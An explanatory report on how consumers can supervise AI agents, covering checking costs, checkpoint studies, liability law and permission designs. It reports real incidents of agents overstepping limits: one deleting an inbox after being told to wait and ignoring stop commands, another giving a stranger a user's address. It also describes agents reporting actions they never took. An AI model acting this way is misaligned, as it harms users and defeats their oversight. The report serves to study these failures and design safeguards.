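The numbers in this example are invented. A woman has an agent that gets one purchase in 500 wrong. When she checks a purchase, she catches 60% of mistakes. Each check takes 20 seconds, which costs her about 11 cents if she values her time at $20 an hour. If a wrong purchase goes through, she loses the full price.

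| Purchase | Average loss if she never checks (p × L) | Average saving from checking (p × d × L) | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 grocery order | 8 cents | about 5 cents | 11 cents |
| $900 non-refundable flight | $1.80 | $1.08 | 11 cents |

She should check the flight but not the groceries. With these numbers, checking becomes worthwhile at about $92. If she could cancel the flight for free, L would be close to zero and she wouldn't need to check it either.

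She can also choose how carefully to check. Suppose spending a full minute on the airline's own page would raise her chance of catching a mistake from 60% to 95%. The extra 40 seconds would cost her about 22 cents and save another 63 cents on the flight, but only 3 cents on the groceries.

### How a grocery habit fails on flights

Suppose a shopper orders groceries 50 times a year and flies four times. If she never checks the groceries, there is about a 90% chance that no order will be wrong that year. By then she may tap "allow" without reading. When the agent's request to book a $900 flight appears in the same box with the same button, she approves that without reading too.

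Her 50 good orders are some evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes, but not of how much a mistake would cost. The flight costs more than 22 times as much as the groceries. If she is equally relaxed about both, she has ignored the cost of a mistake, which is the part of the rule that changed.

Checking only the flights would leave her $3.88 a year better off on average than never checking. Checking all 54 purchases would leave her only 72 cents better off, because the time she spent checking groceries would use up most of what she saved on flights.

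These sums are small because the agent in the example is very reliable. They are also averages, and she would actually face a rare loss of $900. If losing that much would leave her unable to pay the rent, she should treat L as more than $900 and check more often.

### Users don't know how often the agent is wrong

The example gives the woman in Chicago her agent's error rate, one purchase in 500. A real user has to estimate the rate from her own experience, which is less informative than she might think. An agent that got 6% of orders wrong would still have about a 5% chance of completing 50 in a row correctly. At that error rate, checking a $40 order would save $1.44 on average, so she should check every one.

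To rule out an error rate above one in 500 with the same confidence, she would need about 1,500 correct orders in a row, or nearly 30 years of weekly shopping. The company would probably have updated the agent many times by then. Errors she didn't notice would also make the agent's record look better than it was.

This gives her a reason to check more at first than she would under the rule. Each early check may catch a mistake and also helps her learn how often the agent makes them, but the rule includes only the first benefit. So it could be sensible to check the first 20 grocery orders but not the 200th, as long as she starts checking again when the agent takes on a different kind of task.

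### Tired users and other people's losses

The chance that checking reveals a mistake also varies. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) argues that perfect vigilance is impossible, so even a rested and willing person will miss some mistakes, and a tired one will miss more. In Anthropic's test, people who had already seen 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands. If the woman in Chicago were that inattentive, checking her $900 flight would save about 9 cents and cost 11 cents.

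The rule's arithmetic would then justify not checking, since a glance that almost never catches anything wastes her time. But she would still be exposed to the whole risk. She would do better to read fewer prompts and read them well. If reading grocery prompts makes her less attentive to flights, each one she reads costs her more than 11 cents, and ignoring them could be part of supervising the agent properly.

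The rule's answer also depends on whose losses it includes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her agent might email a spreadsheet containing a colleague's salary to the wrong person, causing her $20 worth of embarrassment and the colleague $500 worth of harm. With the same error rate and the same chance of catching a mistake, checking is worth about 2 cents if she considers only herself and about 62 cents if she counts them both, so she could be rational about her own interests and still check too little.

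### Small errors add up over many steps

A flight booking may look like one action to the user, but the agent has to search, pick dates, choose a fare and fill in several forms. If every step has to be right and mistakes occur independently, the chance that the whole task succeeds is the reliability of one step multiplied by itself once for each step:

chance of success = (reliability per step)^(number of steps)

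| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would therefore fail at nearly one in five 20-step tasks. To fail at only one in 500 bookings of 20 steps each, it could get only about one step in 10,000 wrong. The real odds may be better than those in the table, because agents sometimes correct their mistakes and some mistakes don't matter. But a user who watches a few steps go well can easily overestimate the chance that the whole task will succeed.

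### When in a long task should the user check?

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should stop and ask its user to check its work. They first watched eight people use three agents for five tasks, including planning a trip and filling an online cart with pizza ingredients. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step didn't appeal either, and one participant said that in that case, "I'd rather do it myself".

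One common error was that the agent reported one action but performed another. In the travel task, for example, it listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. When participants found something wrong, they usually went through four stages, which Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They compared the result with what they wanted, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it repeated the work from there.

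Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize total time. A checkpoint always takes time, but it limits how far back the user has to search and how much the agent has to redo. The model works backwards from the end of the task. For each step, it calculates the expected time for every possible next checkpoint, accounting for the chance that the user finds a mistake there, and picks the quickest.

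As a simplified example, suppose a task has ten steps of ten seconds each, and a check also takes ten seconds. If each step is 90% reliable and the user checks only at the end, the agent will have to redo about 4.1 steps on average, because it must redo everything from the first mistake onward. Adding a check halfway through reduces that to about 2.6 steps, which saves about 15 seconds for a ten-second check. If each step is 99% reliable, the extra check saves only about two seconds and isn't worth making.

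The full model behaves the same way. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it placed a check after nearly every step when reliability was 70% or lower, and only one, at the end, when reliability was 99%. When one part of the task was more error-prone than the rest, it placed more checks there.

The researchers then tested the model on 48 people from a university community, most of whom used chatbots at least weekly. Each person supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played *Overcooked*, a cooking video game. They did each task twice with different content, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times. Each person also did one extra run without a mistake, so they wouldn't expect one every time.

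With the model's checkpoints, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.5% less. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for *Overcooked* and 7% for image editing. It also depended heavily on when the mistake occurred. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred checking at the end.

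The time saving is probably smaller in everyday use. Both runs in each comparison contained a mistake, but at the error rates the researchers gave the model, about a third of runs would have had none. In those runs, extra checks only add time. A newer agent that makes fewer mistakes would reduce the saving further.

The model also sets d to 1, which assumes that a user who checks will always recognise a mistake. In the first study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 runs. In three of those runs, they saw that something had gone wrong but expected the agent to correct itself.

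People's own sense of when to check wasn't a good guide. Some participants wanted fewer checks on shopping because it seemed trivial, although the agents often got it wrong. That may have been reasonable, since a wrong item in a basket does little harm, but the mistakes still frustrated them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep a running estimate of its reliability at each kind of step. The estimate might start at 90%, based on nine successes and one failure, and reach 95% after ten more successes.

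The model's most serious limitation for consumers is that it counts only time. A wrong flight counts as a few steps to redo, even if the agent has already paid for it. At 99% reliability per step, about 15% of 16-step tasks would contain a mistake, and a user following the model would check only once, after the last step. By then the agent may have bought the ticket or sent the email. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose that future versions include money and other harms, with compulsory checks before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems.

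## What has gone wrong when personal agents acted, and who bore the loss?

The Lisbon traveller's wrong ticket is a made-up example, but agents have caused real losses. In 2026, one agent deleted a woman's email and another sent a stranger to a man's home. Neither agent was buying anything, so a refund for mistaken purchases would not have helped.

### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, ran the AI agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. In February 2026 she asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox.

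Yue had used the same set-up on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to keep working, a step called *compaction*. Willison (2026) quotes her explanation that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

The agent was able to delete email, but Yue had authorised it only to make suggestions. Its commands appeared in her chat, along with a note that it would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except emails on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked it what was going on. By 6:03 she had told it to stop three times, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

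She was already watching, so closer attention would hardly have helped at that point. She needed a stop command that worked. Yan uses the case to show that a plain-language instruction doesn't necessarily limit what an agent can do. If the agent had been unable to delete anything, losing the instruction would have done much less harm.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Her weeks of testing were good evidence that the agent would wait for permission, but only in an inbox too small to trigger compaction. A shopper who approves a flight booking without reading it, after several good grocery orders, makes a similar mistake.

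### A buyer at the door

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. He told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer his address without his knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, describes a screenshot of Muse's own summary of the evening. According to that summary, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although he was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

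Meta and Robb disagreed about whether he had allowed this. David Singleton, a Meta executive, first said that in similar cases Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the permission covered. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had given Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He thought Muse would answer questions and ask him again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. He later learned that the permission also covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb said Meta planned to make the prompt clearer.

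Both men can be right. Robb had let Muse send messages, and a message is enough to accept an offer or give out an address. Meta is stricter about buying. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that the company requires separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Robb was selling, so the single setting that allowed messages could let Muse commit him to a deal.

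Robb might have caught the problem by reading the Marketplace conversation before the buyer set out, but he had handed over the listing to avoid that work. Reading the permission prompt more carefully would have helped only if the prompt had made clear what "Allow Always" covered. Meta plans to rewrite the prompt, which suggests that it was unclear.

Robb ended up with an unsold keyboard and a bad rating. The buyer, who had not chosen to use an agent, made a wasted trip and waited outside for about 20 minutes.

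### What people report on Reddit

These incidents became news partly because they involved a safety researcher and a man with an online audience. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looked for less prominent cases in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. It covered *delegation failures*, in which an agent handles a task in a way the user did not expect or want, and excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable enough, such as when it failed to solve a coding problem.

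The researchers used a language model to help them find 4,367 posts describing at least one failure, and 6,623 failures in all. They sorted the failures into 23 types. The table shows the types that matter most to consumers, with examples from the cases above or from the Lisbon trip.

| What the agent does | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores an explicit instruction | Deletes email after the user told it to wait | 13.0% |
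| Reports an action it never took | Confirms a booking that doesn't exist | 10.3% |
| Goes beyond the task | Pays for extra legroom | 7.5% |
| Takes a serious step without asking | Agrees to a stranger's visit | 4.2% |
| Discloses information it shouldn't | Gives out a home address | 2.5% |
| Asks when it should go ahead | Requests approval to open a calendar it already has permission to read | 1.2% |

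The most common type, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. This wastes time and computing power but is less likely to leave a consumer with an unexpected charge, such as one for the wrong flight.

People complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask for approval as about agents that asked unnecessarily. This doesn't show that people are happy to answer more approval prompts, which other evidence suggests tire them. People who find prompts annoying can often turn them off, and a needless prompt gives them little to post about.

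A failure rate can't be calculated from the 4,367 posts, about 2.7% of the total, because one post may cover a single task or months of use, and many posts weren't about a particular task. In a check against human judgements, the language model missed about a third of the failures. The communities consisted largely of programmers and people who run AI models on their own computers, because Mittal and colleagues found that communities for other uses were too small and inactive to study.

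Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of complaints over the 18 months, while complaints about wasted time and resources rose. The researchers suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them longer tasks.

### The failures people expect to miss

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who used agents often. Each person read short scenarios about five of the 23 types of failure and rated from 1 to 5 how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

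People generally expected the most serious types of failure to be the hardest to notice. The rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People rated bypassing a security control 4.24 for seriousness and exposing private information 4.14, compared with 1.93 for asking for permission unnecessarily. They also rated taking serious steps without asking and reporting actions that never happened as both serious and hard to catch.

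The study measured expectations, so it can't show which failures people would catch in practice. The two ratings may also be linked because people reasonably consider a failure more serious if it can go on doing damage unnoticed. The finding still matters for supervision because people are least confident of spotting the failures they most want to prevent.

People who had experienced a type of failure were more willing to keep delegating than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. They also rated the failure 0.6 points less serious and about half a point easier to notice. Real failures may be milder than imagined ones. But people can report only the failures they noticed, and the study recruited frequent users, so anyone who had given up on agents after a serious failure was unlikely to take part. Only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of private information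 said it had happened to them, though it could have happened to others without their knowledge.

People also forgot failures they had noticed. Before showing participants any scenarios, the researchers asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind under study. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later rated that type said they had experienced it. Users who judge an agent by the mistakes they remember will probably overestimate its reliability.

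Participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing their instructions to the agent (36% of their longer-term remedies). Yue's instruction was already clear, but the agent lost it. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting what the agent could do, which would have protected Yue better. One participant who had experienced a failure had started reviewing every change directly instead of trusting the agent's summary.

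These results come from a narrow group. Of the participants, 45% worked in software engineering, 32% worked in research, and two-thirds were aged 25 to 34. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, so the figures for individual types are rough.

### Who shoppers expect to pay

A shopper who receives the wrong product needs someone to refund her, whereas a programmer can often discard an agent's bad work and start again. Chain Store Age reports that in the survey by Riskified, the fraud-prevention company, 50.8% of shoppers thought the AI platform should be responsible for mistaken purchases, 23.2% said the retailer or brand, and 18.7% said themselves. The survey covered 2,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to *73% Use AI for Shopping. 55% Won’t Let It Buy Anything* (Vaughn, 2026).

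It isn't clear exactly what people were agreeing to, because Riskified says the question was about "unauthorized purchases", while Chain Store Age's account also includes erroneous ones. If an agent buys a television when its user asked only for prices, she never authorised the purchase. She did authorise a purchase if she asked for a Friday flight and the agent bought a Saturday one, but not the one it made. Someone could reasonably expect the platform to pay for the television but not the flight.

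### What the law already covers

Existing law mostly protects shoppers from dishonest sellers, faulty goods and stolen cards. None of these protections fits well when an agent buys the wrong thing from an honest seller.

In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract for its user even if nobody reviewed its actions. An airline that sold a ticket to the traveller's agent could therefore argue that she must honour the sale. Federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a charge generally counts as authorised if the cardholder let someone else use the card. The traveller could reply that she allowed the agent to buy only a flight that arrived before the wedding. A court would have to decide how rules about lending a card to a person apply to software.

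Online shoppers in the European Union have 14 days to withdraw from most purchases without giving a reason, and the UK has a similar rule. This helps if an agent orders the wrong television, because the right applies no matter who made the mistake. But it doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for particular dates or fresh food, all of which people might ask an agent to buy.

A revised EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows people to claim for the destruction of data they don't use for work, but not for a purely financial loss such as a wasted ticket. Someone in Yue's position who could show that the agent was defective might therefore have a stronger claim over a personal inbox than the traveller would over her flight. That person would have little to claim, though, if they could restore the emails from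 the trash for free.

In the UK, credit-card companies share liability with the seller if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents what it is selling, provided the purchase cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The traveller's £142 ticket is within that range, but the airline neither broke the contract nor misrepresented the ticket. She might have a claim against the company behind her agent, because a business that sells a service to consumers must carry it out with reasonable care and skill. She would have to show that the company had been careless, and one wrong date may not be enough to prove that.

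Robb's buyer would probably have less protection than any of these shoppers. Consumer law mainly covers people dealing with businesses, and he was buying a keyboard from another private individual.

### Guidance for businesses that use agents

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, published guidance on AI agents in March 2026. It makes a business responsible for its agent's actions "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

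RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* describes the guidance as not legally binding and aimed at businesses that use agents to deal with customers, for example to answer questions or process refunds. If an airline's agent wrongly told the traveller that the Saturday flight would arrive before the ceremony, the airline would be as responsible as if an employee had made the mistake. Responsibility is less clear when her own agent gets the date wrong. She could argue that the company running it is responsible on the same principle, because it also provides her with a service, but the airline is not to blame for another company's software.

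The law firm Linklaters says the CMA starts from the position that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision or delegates it to a bot. It also asks whether current rules would be enough if shoppers and sellers both used agents that dealt directly with each other. According to TLT, another law firm, the CMA and three other British regulators asked for views on agents and consumers in late 2025, and the CMA later published a wider policy paper on the subject on the same day as the guidance.

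### A card company's promise

Card companies can offer more protection than the law requires. In April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect customers from mistaken purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). *The next generation of commerce* (American Express, 2026) limits this protection to eligible customers who have authorised a registered agent to make the purchase. The agent must also send American Express the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", in effect a verified record of what the customer wanted. At the time, the company described the protection as a future service and was still developing the technical rules for registering agents.

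The traveller's claim would depend on what the record contained. If it included her request to arrive the day before the wedding, American Express could see that the agent had bought the wrong ticket. But the Saturday flight would match a record that contained only "flight to Lisbon, up to £200".

Her own approval could also count against her. Suppose the agent chose the wrong flight, but it showed her a prompt with the Saturday date and she clicked "allow" without reading it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people nominally in charge of an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Approval prompts could put consumers in the same position, especially if they often approve actions they should refuse, as people did in the experiments on such prompts.

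### Would refunds make people check less?

Economists use the term *moral hazard* for people taking less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Refunds could have this effect on approvals. For the woman in Chicago, whose agent gets one purchase in 500 wrong, checking a $900 flight takes 11 cents' worth of time and saves $1.08 on average. If she thinks there is a 90% chance of a full refund, her expected loss from a mistake falls from $900 to $90, and checking saves slightly less than her time is worth, so it makes sense for her to stop checking.

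If she had to spend an hour claiming the refund, that would cost her another $20 at the same value of time, and checking would be worthwhile again. She should also count losses that a refund wouldn't cover, such as missing a wedding.

If she wrongly expects a refund, she may check too little and still bear the full loss. This makes the Riskified result more worrying, because people who think the platform should pay may also assume that it will. The survey didn't cover that assumption.

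Evidence from other settings is mixed on whether people take less care when they are protected from losses. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s, families with free medical care used considerably more than families who had to pay part of the cost. But seeing a doctor is a deliberate choice, while people often stop reading prompts out of habit. Beck and colleagues found that a small bonus didn't make people check an AI's work more accurately. Drivers also became distracted even when their own safety was at stake. If attention responds weakly to what people stand to lose, a refund might not reduce it much.

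None of the approval experiments by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues varied who would pay for a mistake, so they can't settle this. A direct test would be to promise some shoppers a full refund and others none, plant the same wrong purchases in both groups, and compare how many each group caught.

Refunds could reduce total harm even if they made people less careful. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply. An agent's maker can look for errors across millions of purchases and fix their cause, while a shopper sees only her own orders and can't change the software. A company that had to pay for wrong flights would have a stronger reason to make its agent check the date. It would also have to guard against customers who changed their minds and blamed the agent.

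## Which designs help people notice the actions that matter?

The traveller has to land by Friday 11 June, but her agent has bought a ticket for Saturday. A refund repays her after the purchase, but a better interface might prevent it. Designers have proposed several kinds, which the table applies to her trip.

| Design | What she has to do | Would it stop the Saturday flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Preview before payment | Read the itinerary | Yes, if it shows the date and she reads it |
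| Approval of a whole plan | Read the agent's list of steps | Only if the plan already names the flight |
| Permission limited in scope | Allow only flights that land by 11 June | Yes, if the software applies the rule correctly |
| Spending limit | Set a maximum, such as £200 | No, because the ticket costs £142 |
| Undo | Notice the mistake and cancel | No, though a refundable fare would return her money |
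| Automated review | Answer when the software flags something | Yes, if the software compares the date with her request |
| A question that makes her think | Type the date she needs before seeing the flight | Yes, if she notices that the dates differ |

### What researchers and companies offer

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents either ask for approval constantly or review actions opaquely. They also examined 21 research proposals for agent permissions. Twelve are designed so that users don't have to write detailed rules, for example by accepting ordinary language or predicting what a person would allow. Eleven state the rules in a precise notation that a program can check. Twelve enforce the rules through ordinary code or the user's own decisions rather than an AI model's judgement, but none of the 21 proposals does all three.

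Only six of the 21 clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later. Most of the five commercial agents did better on this, but Anthropic's Claude Cowork had no setting for withdrawing a session's access to a folder.

The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", yet it created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner found no way to prevent this except by disabling the email tool entirely. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a person who picks that setting will reasonably expect Claude to ask first. Anthropic has changed its defaults since those tests.

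### Showing people more before they approve

The students whose agent emailed a professor wanted a preview, but Pochampally and colleagues did not test whether a preview would have helped them catch a bad email. Hossain and colleagues came closer to testing this in an experiment with four approval screens, which showed people different amounts of information about the same requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
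|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including files and recipients | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging those facts may also have helped, but with 20 people per screen, that difference could be due to chance. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with both the rearranged screen and the log.

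People took about twice as long with the fullest screens as with the short description, and rated the work as more demanding. But half the requests in this experiment were unsafe. Someone whose agent is nearly always right might soon skim a long screen as quickly as a short one.

More detail can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser and displays a record of its steps. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the record's claim that the agent had put three items in a food order, but the basket held only two.

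The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people tested it and found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The test was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but a clearer record evidently doesn't guarantee one.

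A plan is shorter than a full record and comes before any action, so it is easier to correct. However, people can't use it to catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent usually failed the Japan trip task despite a correct plan. It succeeded only 23% of the time when people could approve or correct each action, and 6% when they couldn't intervene. Letting people intervene brought no clear gain on most of the other tasks.

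### Permissions that cover less

A permission limited in scope allows some uses of a tool and excludes others. With *AC4A* (2026), a research system, a person can type a request to give an agent access to her calendar for July. The software turns this into a formal permission, which she can review and change before it takes effect. She also has to keep track of overlapping permissions, because if two cover the same dates, removing one leaves the agent with access.

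Permission prompts usually offer a choice between "allow once" and "always allow". "Always allow" can cover far more than people intend, as Matt Robb found when the permission he had given Muse to send messages also let it give out his address. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices. When an agent tries to email a report, for example, the user can allow it to attach files from one folder and send them to one recipient. ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent tries to go beyond those limits.

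Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary permission screen. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary screen. These permissions let 41.9% of the agent's actions go ahead without another prompt. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

The study is good evidence that people will hand over some decisions in advance if the permission is narrow. It doesn't show that they stopped more wrong actions, because the main comparison measured which permissions they granted. Someone who chooses "allow once" every time also gives away less, at least if she reads the prompts. Only 3 of the 16 participants said beforehand that they read them carefully.

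Li and colleagues also replayed 50 work sessions from six software developers. They identified 291 actions that went beyond what a developer had already allowed, such as deleting a folder in a different project. ConLeash detected 278 of them and Anthropic's automated check caught 6. This comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's definition of a boundary, while Anthropic's check is designed to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves. Many of the 291 actions may have been harmless, and users can still approve the ones that ConLeash flags.

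Rules in ordinary language also depend on software interpreting them correctly. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote in their own words, but "don't touch my photos" was too vague for it. Yan tested a program that sorts an agent's tools by what they do, such as deleting or sending. When set to block a category, it missed 14% of the tools in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. People also have to be willing to decide in advance, and in Yan's experiment most of the participants' rules only required the agent to ask.

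Programmers can limit an agent with a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where it can work without asking permission. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But a sandbox can block legitimate work, and many products then offer to run the blocked command outside it. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push people to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, such as the files the agent is meant to edit.

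### Predicting what a person would allow

Software could set permissions for people by learning from their past choices. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which information it could share in situations involving health, money and entertainment. They then built a model that predicted each person's decisions from their own earlier choices and those of similar people.

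The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, and an assistant with that accuracy would still get one or two of every ten decisions wrong. Accuracy was 94.4% among the model's most confident predictions. It was 66.9% for people with no history, but even one to four earlier requests improved this noticeably.

Even when a model correctly predicts what access a user would grant, granting it can be a mistake. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much access or too little, and a model that copies their choices will copy those mistakes. The decisions were also hypothetical and covered only data sharing, so they may not show which other actions people would delegate. For example, a traveller who would let her agent give an airline her passport number may still want to choose the flight herself.

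### Undo and spending limits

People can ignore an undo option until something goes wrong, so it doesn't wear out their attention. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether someone could reverse them exactly, make up for them, recover from them with difficulty, or not reverse them at all. The agent's software can use these classes to decide when to ask for approval. In tests on recorded sessions, one version caught more of the actions it was meant to catch, but it also asked for approval of slightly more harmless ones.

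The paper argues that an undo button is not enough by itself. Restoring something requires a copy of its earlier state, the authority to put it back and a tested recovery method. Restoring an old version of a document must also not erase later work, and the action must not have had irreversible effects outside the system. For example, if an agent edits a guest list and emails it to the caterer, restoring the list doesn't recall the email.

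Undo has done well in testing, at least for files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. They gave agents 11 tasks in which a command caused hidden damage. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but it stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less with it.

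The user still has to review the changes at the end and may accept them all without reading them. YoloFS also can't undo a leak, and leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful file operations in the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

A spending limit caps losses even if nobody notices a mistake, but a wrong purchase can cost the same as a right one. In Yan's simulated day, the two unrequested purchases were $12 of travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, so an assistant with a $50 limit could have bought both. A $10 limit would have blocked them, but it would also have blocked the $35 airport ride the user needed. The limit also has to apply to total spending, or an agent could make ten purchases of $49. None of these experiments tested how people choose a limit or whether they supervise an agent less after setting one. Michael and Roesner list attacks that spend users'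 money on unintended tasks among the threats future permission systems should consider.

### Making people think before they accept

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call such interruptions *cognitive forcing functions*. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested them on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was wrong a quarter of the time.

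Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows which ingredient people chose to replace when the AI was wrong.

| How people worked | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| With an immediate suggestion | 64% | 8% |
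| With a forcing design | 48% | 27% |
| Without AI | not applicable | 49% |

Designs that forced people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing wrong advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people using these designs did no better than people who saw suggestions immediately.

The experiment gives mixed evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most, a second finding researchers often cite it for. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. With those designs, they also trusted the AI slightly less and wanted to use the system slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted the AI more and liked using it more did tend to do worse when it was wrong.

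Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to agent-style plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

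People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that approach. However, that group did reliably better than the people who considered a changed step, but not reliably better than those who were asked no question. A further analysis that adjusted for the task and for differences between people even linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. The experiment therefore gives designers little reason to add either question. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although the combination brought no reliable improvement.

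These experiments involved meals and documents, and accepting a mistake had no consequences. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to use similar questions when the stakes are high, such as asking users what they are assuming when they approve an action, or having them record their own decision before they see the agent's. If the traveller typed "11 June" before seeing the flight, she could compare two dates instead of making a vague check. But if the agent asked for this with every grocery order, she might learn to type anything, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

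### Should software take over the approving?

Asking users to approve every action can be less safe than asking about a few, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), because each request uses up attention. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread. If a user stops 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's test, she will stop fewer than one of the ten on average. If software instead asks her about only 20 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, and she stops 17% of those nine, she will stop about 1.5. Software that blocked the nine without asking her would stop far more dangerous actions than either approach.

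Someone still has to decide what counts as dangerous. In the same paper, reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An assistant whose threshold for asking suits one user will therefore ask another too often or too rarely.

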